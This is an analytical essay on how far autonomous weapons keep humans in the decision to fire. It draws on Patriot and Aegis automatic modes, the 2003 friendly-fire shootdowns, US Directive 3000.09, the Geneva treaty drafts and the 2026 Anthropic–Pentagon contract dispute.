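Any mechanism that stops a weapon from attacking without a person will sometimes stop an attack that a person would have approved. Nuclear planners called their version of this the always/never dilemma, because a weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never otherwise. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness.

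The most obvious drawback of requiring a person to approve a drone's attack just before it fires is that an enemy can protect the target by jamming the link. Suppose a force finds 100 launchers and jamming prevents approval for 30 of them. Those 30 survive, at least for the moment, even if the drones identified every one correctly. Engineers can reduce this problem without removing the person. In Ukraine, both sides have flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the fibre limits their range and can snag. A commander can also approve particular targets before the drone enters the jammed area, provided that the facts behind the approval will not change before it attacks.

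Human approval also takes time. Altmann estimates seconds for communication and perhaps minutes for deliberation. This delay hardly matters against a weak opponent, but against an equal one it can mean losing the target, or losing the drone before it fires. Altmann nevertheless supports a ban, partly because two autonomous forces reacting to each other at machine speed could escalate a crisis. In such a crisis, both governments may want the delay that human approval adds.

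The usual reply to these objections is that a weapon without approval should hold fire. A missed target can often be attacked tomorrow, but nobody can undo a strike on a school bus. The reply is persuasive when the target poses no immediate danger. Let *q* be the chance that an object is the launcher it appears to be, *L* the number of civilians the launcher would kill if the weapon held fire, and *W* the number the weapon would kill by striking the wrong vehicle. If nobody else is nearby, the expected civilian deaths are

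holding fire: *q* × *L*
firing: (1 − *q*) × *W*

Suppose *q* is 0.95 and *W* is 4. Firing then kills 0.2 civilians on average. If the launcher has no rockets left, *L* is zero and holding fire is better. If the launcher is about to kill five people in a town, holding fire leads to 4.75 deaths on average. The calculation leaves out the moral objections to letting a machine decide.

A weapon out of contact may be unable to determine which case it is in. Jamming can also coincide with smoke, decoys and damaged sensors, which reduce *q*. The designer or commander therefore has to choose a default for a whole class of situations. For attacks on vehicles in populated areas, holding fire is usually better, because *L* is often small and the weapon's estimate of it is unreliable. Defence against an incoming missile is the clearest exception, because the crew may die if the weapon waits for a person.

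A machine can also cause harm while holding fire. An armed drone that has lost contact still has to land somewhere, perhaps with a live weapon on board. The US Department of Defense guide describes an uncrewed ground vehicle that rolls down a slope into people or other vehicles when communications fail. It also describes a boat whose steering cable broke and whose preset "safe" response was to spin until it ran out of fuel. The guide recommends that operators be able to choose alternative recovery points before or during a mission, and that designers plan how to make unused weapons safe.

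Gubrud and Altmann would allow an exception for defensive systems where people are too slow, but only under human supervision and never against human targets. If there were time for a human decision, the system would have to wait for one until safety required an automatic response. This is a sensible limit on when the weapon may fire by itself, but the exception requires the weapon to have an automatic mode. It therefore can't have a lock that prevents it from ever firing without human approval, and whether a person gets to approve a particular shot depends on the software's estimate of how much time is left.

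## Weapons that let the commander choose the human role

Some air defence weapons have had an automatic mode for decades. A crew can either approve each shot or let the weapon fire by itself, using the same radar, software and missiles. Whether a person decides to attack depends on the weapon's setting and on the orders about when to use automatic mode.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. The US Navy says it can search for, track and engage targets and assess the result by itself (quoted by Saxon, 2016, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*). Aegis is a combat system that links a warship's radar to its missiles. Patriot is a land-based missile battery that the US Army introduced in 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and later adapted to intercept ballistic missiles.

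In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air defence systems and found that such systems generally have two modes. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the weapon fires at whatever meets its programmed criteria, and the operator can only veto.

Patriot's equivalent of manual mode is called semi-automatic. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while a battery in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operator can abort the missile in flight. Automatic mode gives people few other chances to influence an engagement, so the choice between modes is close to all or nothing.

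Orders about Patriot's mode have come from several levels and have changed over time. In 1984 the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army then made it the usual mode. Within the rules of engagement, the captain of an Aegis ship decides which kinds of contact the system may engage by itself, and the crew enter those decisions as rules in the computer. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) notes that Aegis and Patriot can both return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

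A government can also set the human role for its whole force. In 2014 a British minister told Parliament that Phalanx could acquire targets by itself but that a human had to authorise the release of weapons. He was describing British practice, since the gun can fire without such authorisation. His statement left open whether a person had to authorise each burst or could authorise the gun to fire automatically for a time.

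Commanders can choose only modes that engineers have built. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. According to Hawley, Patriot's designers included it partly because it was available, although Patriot works in lower airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that decisions like this, made years before a battle with little input from crews, can set the crews up to fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for effective oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service.

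### How many seconds a person has

The main reason for an automatic mode is lack of time. In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar detects a missile 10 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 700 metres per second. The crew want to intercept it at least 2 kilometres out so that debris does not hit the ship. The system needs 4 seconds to confirm the detection and establish a track, and the interceptor takes 2 seconds to fly 2 kilometres.

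| Step | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Missile detected at 10 km | – | 14.3 s |
| Final 2 km, where a hit comes too late | 2.9 s | 11.4 s |
| Detection and tracking | 4.0 s | 7.4 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 2.0 s | 5.4 s |

The operator has 5.4 seconds to decide. If she needs 3 seconds to read the display and approve a shot, she can deal with one missile but not with two that arrive together. She also has less time if the radar detects the missile later, as often happens when a missile flies just above the waves. If *D* is the detection distance in kilometres, the time left for her decision, in seconds, is

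(*D* − 2) / 0.7 − 6

This falls below 3 seconds when *D* is less than about 8.3 kilometres, so she can no longer approve even one shot in time. It reaches zero at 6.2 kilometres, where the system must launch as soon as it has a track.

In automatic mode, the operator has the same 5.4 seconds to veto the shot as she would have had to approve it, but the weapon fires if she does nothing. To make a real decision, she would have to act earlier, for example by authorising the system to engage anything that approaches from a certain direction above a certain speed during the next ten minutes. She would then be setting the criteria for an attack without examining the object that meets them.

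### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of Patriot's eleven engagements destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen wrongly identified a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent the jet an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the jet.

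The inquiry found many contributing causes:

- **Classification.** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the types Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met them.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
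- **Communications.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about other traffic in the area.
- **Training.** The Army had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

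The Ministry of Defence does not say which mode the crew used, but its account describes them deciding and then launching, which suggests semi-automatic operation. However, Bode and Watts say that American forces used Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

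The US Army's board of inquiry concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

Changing the mode would probably not have saved the Tornado. Its track met every criterion for an attack, so a battery set to engage missiles automatically would have fired. In semi-automatic mode a person had to approve. This crew had time and could refuse, but they had little to go on except the computer's label and the missing reply, and lacked independent information that might have exposed the mistake.

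Semi-automatic mode would have given the F/A-18 a better chance of surviving. Bringing the launchers to ready would not have fired a missile without separate approval. The crew might still have approved the shot, because they believed a ballistic missile was coming, but the mode would at least have prevented a launch that the tactical director did not intend. The standby arrangement was an improvised human check on an automatic weapon, and it failed because one order both readied the launchers and released the shot. The US Department of Defense's later advice to require separate messages for arming and firing addresses this problem.

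### Drones that finish an attack without their pilot

Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target, have extended the choice of human role from defensive weapons to offensive ones. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, people usually approve their strikes, but some of these weapons appear able to attack without approval. It can be hard to tell from a manufacturer's statements whether a weapon has this ability. In 2015 Israel Aerospace Industries told Saxon that a person was always in the loop when its Harpy acquired targets, but its promotional material described the Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously.

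In Ukraine, most attack drones still have a pilot who steers by video. Jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears its target, so both sides have fitted some drones with software that can take over. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the drone follows it until impact even if the picture disappears.

Some weapons guide themselves to a target that a person has chosen. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target defined beforehand. By that standard, the SPICE-250 bomb is not autonomous when a pilot assigns it a specific target. But a drone that loses contact with its pilot and then searches the road for anything that looks like a truck is choosing the target itself.

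A drone that is guiding itself to a target the pilot marked can end up choosing the target itself. If the marked truck drives under some trees and two similar trucks come out, a drone that continues towards the better match has chosen between them, and it may destroy a truck that nobody selected. A designer could keep the choice with the pilot by making the drone break off whenever it loses sight of the marked truck, but it would then hit fewer targets. Software that can find a marked truck again may also be able to find an unmarked one, so a small software change might be enough to turn a guided drone into an autonomous weapon.

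### Reasons to leave the choice to commanders

The best argument for operational choice is that no single mode suits every situation. Although Hawley is a severe critic of how the Army used Patriot, he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. He also warns that crews can supervise the system too closely and restrict it too much. The same battery might need automatic mode during a missile attack and semi-automatic mode an hour later, when friendly aircraft are returning. If engineers locked it into either mode, it would be dangerous at one of those times.

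Supporters also point out that people make serious mistakes. Cummings's article in Technology and Society cites research showing that people under time pressure tend to overlook relevant information, and notes that a similar argument led to automated defences such as Patriot. In January 2020 an Iranian crew operating a Tor missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach his superiors. Bode and Watts could not establish which mode the crew had used. But Iran said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The two fly so differently that the software would probably not have confused them, which suggests that a person made the mistake.

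A better-documented case is that of the American cruiser *Gettysburg*, which shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another on 22 December 2024, after an attack by Houthi forces in Yemen. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation blamed the captain's decision to fire, but also found that the identification system was faulty and that the sailors on watch did not know it. Others ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of its strike group.

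The *Gettysburg* case shows that a human decision can be a poor safeguard, but not that automatic mode would have done better, because the software would have relied on the same faulty identification system. Work reports that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, and that human operators made most of those errors. But people also made most of the identifications, so these figures cannot show whether machines would have made fewer mistakes.

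As an article in War on the Rocks points out, people also exercise judgment when they test a weapon and decide to field it. But that judgment does not help an operator decide whether a particular symbol on her screen is a missile or a Tornado jet.

### How an exception becomes the default

Critics reply that commanders will not reserve automatic mode for emergencies. Patriot is their best evidence. Crews first used the mode in combat against Scuds, when time really was short. Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it came to rely on automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training. He had warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and an officer who investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

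The Army had placed great trust in a Patriot mode whose success was doubtful. Bode and Watts report that, according to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the overall share below 9 per cent.

Reliance on automatic mode can reinforce itself, because operators who mostly watch the system lose their skill at identifying aircraft, which makes automatic mode look better by comparison. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its setting. An enemy can also give the commander a strong reason to switch to automatic mode, for example by sending 30 cheap decoys a minute against a crew that can approve only 20 shots a minute.

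Bode and Watts argue that decades of such practice have made a minimal human role seem normal, even though no government formally agreed to it. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, argue more generally that the way armed forces use weapons can set standards of acceptable conduct outside the law. The growth of automation is consistent with this, but it could also have happened because missiles became faster. Distinguishing the two explanations would require records of how often crews use automatic mode when they have time to decide, which armed forces seldom publish.

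Drift can be avoided. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. This was a serious limitation, because a crew often cannot get approval in time to stop a ballistic missile. Work gives the example of LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that the United States developed after the 1991 war to search for missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or more if it flew a shorter distance. It performed well in tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. In both cases, someone with authority accepted a less capable force in return for more human control, which commanders under attack will find much harder to do.

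The ICRC still finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a person supervises almost all of these weapons. But it reports a recent trend towards looser limits on where armed forces may use them and against which targets. If that continues, evidence from air defence will become a less reliable guide, because a town contains many more things that a drone could mistake for a target.

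### Why an unused automatic mode still matters

A navy might buy a gun with an automatic mode and have its sailors approve every shot for thirty years. Approval would still be a human-or-machine function, as it is for the sentry gun with an "automatic" switch, because the gun's design allows either a person or the software to approve a shot.

Even if the government legally required human approval, the gun could still fire without it. The next captain, a new government or a foreign buyer could choose differently without altering the gun. Patriot's users include Egypt, Germany, Israel, Japan and Saudi Arabia, and an American order about its modes does not bind their crews.

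One compromise would be to divide the function by type of target. The software could approve shots at missiles, which have nobody on board, while a mechanism in the weapon required a person to approve every shot at an aircraft. This fits the moral arguments, since most of them apply only when an attack may kill someone. But the weapon would have to classify the target correctly to apply the right rule. In 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, and it fired the shot that destroyed the F/A-18 at a missile that didn't exist. Under this compromise, the software could have approved both shots.

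## What governments and companies fix and what they leave open

Government rules and, increasingly, contracts with AI companies determine whether a crew may use a weapon's automatic mode. They can reserve a function for people permanently, until machines are reliable enough, or only while a policy lasts. A treaty that banned weapons from selecting people as targets would be permanent in the sense that it would still apply however reliable machines became. A promise to wait for reliable software ends when the software passes its tests, and a ministry's directive lasts until the ministry issues another.

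### The American directive, clause by clause

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements that weapons must meet but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The directive's best-known clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify which functions need this judgment. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over a desert has judged the area, the time and the type of target, while the operator of a sentry gun may judge every vehicle, and both arrangements could be appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of fighting and between functions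 of the same weapon. Officials can therefore accept less human judgment as machines improve, without changing the directive.

Another clause requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator. Suppose a commander gives a drone one hour to search a valley for rocket launchers, and it finds one after 65 minutes. The drone may not extend its own mission, however reliable the identification. The clause reserves the decision about the mission's limits for people, but the drone may still choose its own targets during that hour.

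The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one whose operator must select the individual target or specific group. This definition classifies weapons without reserving target selection for humans. If a manufacturer removes the operator's selection, the weapon becomes autonomous, and the directive allows autonomous weapons subject to other conditions.

The rule on lost communications comes closest to reserving target selection for humans by design. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not select and attack new targets when its link weakens or fails. A drone whose link is jammed may still strike a truck the operator had already chosen, but it may not choose a target itself. The rule applies however reliable the software is. But a developer can avoid it by submitting the same drone for approval as an autonomous weapon.

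To get that approval, a weapon must pass the review by three senior officials. The review reserves for humans a decision about the weapon, which they make years before any particular attack. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons target objects and not people. A Phalanx gun that shoots at missiles qualifies.

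The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

### From the 2012 directive to the 2026 memorandum

Most of these clauses date from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version grew from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits. It added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart to guide officials through the review, and a working group to manage the process. It also extended the exemptions from review to supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon could make that change by itself because the limits were its own policy.

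The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 definition refers only to an "operator". The change does not allow software to be the operator, because, as Sari notes, the 2023 directive defines an operator as a person. A program that approves targets therefore does not turn an autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In July Just Security still described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

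The annual review is meant to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". Each year, reviewers will therefore consider whether machines have made any of the clauses that reserve functions for people unnecessary. The memorandum doesn't require them to drop any clause, and they could also tighten the rules after an accident, but an annual review makes each of these clauses easier to revise.

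The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor who can stop a weapon would satisfy this definition without approving any of the weapon's targets. The definition doesn't require that a person do the monitoring.

The same document shows that a president can end a policy quickly, with only a signature. It rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the associated guidance, which had included a list of prohibited uses.

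### How the Geneva draft defined the weapons

A treaty would be harder to undo. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of governmental experts to agree on elements of an "instrument", a word chosen to cover both a treaty and a non-binding document. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft, known as the "rolling text", as the talks went on.

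The group first had to agree on which weapons the rules would cover. Sari traces the changes through successive drafts:

| Draft | What the weapon does without human intervention | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Identifies, selects and engages a target, or supports these tasks | Covers supporting systems as well |
| November 2024 | Identifies and/or selects, and engages | Drops support; engaging plus either of the other functions is enough |
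| May 2025 | Selects and engages | Treats identifying as part of selecting |
| December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages | Restores "identify" as a separate function |
| June 2026 | Identifies, selects and engages | Excludes a weapon when people determine its specific target or group of targets |

Many delegations preferred the short formula of May 2025 because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are different phases of targeting, and worried that a broad definition would cover existing weapons such as homing missiles. The December draft addressed this concern by requiring all three functions. Under that draft, a weapon could still count as autonomous if a person had set the parameters of its targets.

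Requiring all three functions would let a state avoid the rules if "selecting" means giving final approval, because the state could have someone press a button for every target the software proposes. Sari would therefore return to "select and engage", with "select" understood broadly enough to include identification. This would close part of the loophole, but a state could still claim that an operator who approves every proposal has "determined" the specific target, which would exclude the weapon under the June draft. To settle that, inspectors would need to know whether the operator had the time, information and skill to make a real choice.

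The chair answered some of these questions just before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the weapon selects.

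The chair's test is close to the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which also depends on what the weapon can do once activated. But the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do, and intent plays no part in the chair's test. A gun with an automatic mode can select and engage targets, so the chair's test appears to cover it even if its crew never uses that mode. It is less clear whether the test covers the gun when the crew picks every target by hand, because the exclusion for specific targets might then apply. If it did, switching modes would change whether the gun met the definition.

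### What the Geneva text keeps for people

The paragraph on human judgment and control is the main attempt to say what people must do. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" ensure this judgment and control through five measures:

- **Command.** A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- **Limits on effects.** The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks.
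- **Mission parameters.** The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- **Stopping.** People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- **Place and target.** The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Of the measures in the draft, the one on mission parameters comes closest to reserving a function by design, because it concerns what the weapon is able to do. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for launchers and allows it to attack only when its confidence score is at least 0.95. If it finds nothing, it might find targets by searching the next valley or lowering the threshold to 0.85. Under this measure, either change would need a person's approval, assuming both are significant.

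The word "significantly" leaves room for interpretation. Widening the search by 50 metres to avoid a storm is probably insignificant, but small changes can add up. A weapon that lowered its threshold by 0.01 after each fruitless hour would go from 0.95 to 0.85 in ten hours without making a large change at any one step. A designer could prevent this by comparing every change with the commander's original settings. The measure also doesn't specify how much thought the human intervention requires. Turkey put on record its understanding that the final version allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human has already authorised. This reading keeps the measure effective as long as self-protection doesn't become a reason to attack targets outside those parameters.

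Other measures changed as the talks continued. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the December draft had dropped an earlier requirement for the weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. Similar wording was back by June, but it applied to how the weapons' critical functions work rather than to their effects.

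By contrast, the latest draft dropped a limit on targets. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted that restriction back, along with its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It argues partly from present dangers, since it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. But neither proposed rule has an exception for more reliable machines, so both would be permanent. If they became law, a person would have to select the specific target whenever it was a human being or an object that is not military by nature, such as a civilian truck in military use.

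The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128. Austria said that agreement had required major concessions, as a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared. The chair and the Turkish delegate both referred to the requirement as "control and human judgment", reversing the order of the earlier drafts. In the new order, "human" clearly describes the judgment but not necessarily the control, and a state could use that ambiguity to let software do some of the controlling.

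### Two readings of human judgment and control

Sari finds two possible meanings in this part of the text. It could mean that any division of work between people and machines is acceptable if it ensures that attacks comply with the law. It could also mean that people must always perform certain tasks, and that only the rest can vary with the circumstances.

The readings diverge once a machine becomes better than people at a task. The compliance reading reserves the task for humans only until machines are reliable enough, while the reserved-task reading permanently reserves every task on its list. Suppose a weapon correctly verifies 99.9 per cent of the objects it examines in a certain desert, and trained operators manage 97 per cent. Under the compliance reading, a commander could leave verification to the weapon. Under the reserved-task reading, a person must still do it if verification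 is on the list, even though this may lead to more mistakes.

Most of the evidence from the talks favours the compliance reading. The June draft said that human judgment and control did not imply constant direct human control, and that the appropriate level depended on the context and the weapon's capabilities. The chair described the idea as a means of ensuring compliance, not as an obligation the law of war already contains. Turkey went further in September and recorded its view that the words create no new legal standard. Some delegations objected that the whole notion was too vague.

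Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a campaigners' account of the talks, reports a more constructive answer to the charge that such phrases are vague. The British group Article 36 regarded them as shorthand for the human element, with the specific measures giving it substance. If so, any tasks reserved for humans would be found in the list of measures.

Only the measure on "assessment of legal obligations by a human" clearly supports the reserved-task reading, because it makes no exception for capable machines. Even if it only requires someone to be answerable for the assessment, that person must be human, however good the software becomes. If it requires a person to make the assessment, she could do so before launch, like the commander who sends a Harpy over the desert. The measure would then permanently reserve for humans a judgment about the mission, but not a judgment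 about each target.

Supporters of the reserved-task reading need to say which tasks they mean, but none of the drafts lists them. Sari warns that the standard will remain an "empty shell" until states clarify which tasks they may delegate, and under what conditions. He proposes asking what each machine can do well enough to meet the law's requirements. This would make the standard usable, but it would give up on permanently reserving any part of verification for humans.

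### Positions before the November 2026 conference

The experts recommended that the convention's Review Conference in November endorse their text and decide what should happen next. The positions governments set out a week after the report suggested that deciding the next step would be difficult. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records most of these positions.

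Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control an important way of ensuring compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide on the "specific forms and methods" of that control. Under this approach, international rules would not reserve any particular function for humans, and any human role would last only as long as the national policy requiring it. The United States has also opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough.

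China welcomed the report and supported developing rules further within the convention, through a mandate that everyone could accept. Its support for a ban has been narrow. In a 2022 paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by several features, including that nobody can intervene at any point in the mission and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone that chose its own targets but had a working off switch would not have all these features.

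Austria wanted the conference to open treaty negotiations and argued that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. The ICRC agreed and considered the July draft report a strong enough basis for negotiations, although it wanted any treaty to include its two additional rules. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

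The experts' report recommended that the conference decide on future work by consensus, which would let a single state block treaty negotiations. Turkey had already said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The elements agreed on 4 September leave the nature of any instrument open, so they do not require any state to reserve any function for humans. If the final rules are not binding, even a clause with no end date will depend on each government's willingness to follow it.

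### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A software supplier can also try to reserve functions for humans through its terms of sale. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked the AI company Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets.

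Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the weapons exception in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards and oversight did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability. The exception therefore reserved target selection for people only until machines and safeguards were good enough. Unlike critics who appeal to human dignity, Amodei did not argue that a machine could never rightly choose a target.

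The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted that no company could dictate how the military made operational decisions. The two sides were closer on near-term use of these weapons than the quarrel suggested. They disagreed mainly about who should decide when the restriction ends. Anthropic wanted a contractual limit that the Pentagon could not remove alone, while the Pentagon wanted to rely on the law and on its own policies, which it could revise.

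If a company decides when a weapon is reliable enough, it gains a say over national defence without having been elected, and it may know little about how the weapon will be used. If the Pentagon decides alone, the developer has to supply a model for a task it believes the model will fail at. An independent test with a minimum standard agreed in advance would partly answer both objections, but neither side proposed one in its public statement.

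The Pentagon's deadline passed on 27 February without an agreement. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Under the contract wording that OpenAI published, its system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This resembles Anthropic's exception, but its effect depends on what those other rules require. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause requires human control over a particular attack only if another rule does.

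OpenAI responded to such concerns by saying that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so later changes would not loosen it. That would protect the clause from a later, weaker directive, but the 2023 directive already permits autonomous weapons that pass its review. OpenAI also pointed out that its models would run only in the cloud, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a more practical barrier, because a drone that loses its link also loses the model, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a drone while the link worked.

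One can compare the rules and contract terms by supposing that a future model passed every reliability test its critics could devise:

| Wording | Would people still have to perform the function? | Who could remove the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on human judgment | Some judgment, but officials could accept less of it | The Pentagon |
| Directive 3000.09 on lost communications | Yes, unless the weapon wins approval as autonomous | The Pentagon |
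| Geneva text, compliance reading | Not if the machine ensures compliance with the law | The states that agree on the final rules |
| ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people | Yes | The parties to a treaty |
| Anthropic's exception | No, once safeguards and oversight also existed | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's contract clause | Only where the cited law or policy requires it | OpenAI and the Pentagon together |

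Anthropic sued the government in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the order against the company and the supply-chain designation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. The cases were about whether the government punished a supplier lawfully. A victory for Anthropic would protect its freedom to refuse a contract, but it would not require the Pentagon to keep people in charge of selecting targets, since another company could supply the software.

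The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

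This makes it much harder for a supplier to enforce a restriction by technical means. If Anthropic or OpenAI built a model that would not select targets, and only the company could lift that restriction, the arrangement would probably conflict with the memorandum. It would be different if an American officer could lift the restriction, because the company could not then use it to stop the weapon. Weapons can therefore still be designed to reserve approval for people, but only if the government chooses to order them.

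Congress could require the government to do so. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. Such a statute would stay in force even if the defence secretary changed or software improved. But "authorisation" could mean approving a particular target or approving the launch of a weapon that then finds its own target, as commanders already do when they launch a Harpy.

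## Sorting the functions of one weapon

The Geneva text and the American directive call for human judgment without listing the functions that need it. A state that buys a weapon has to be more specific. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The Australian military lawyer Damian Copeland has proposed a way to conduct this review one function at a time.

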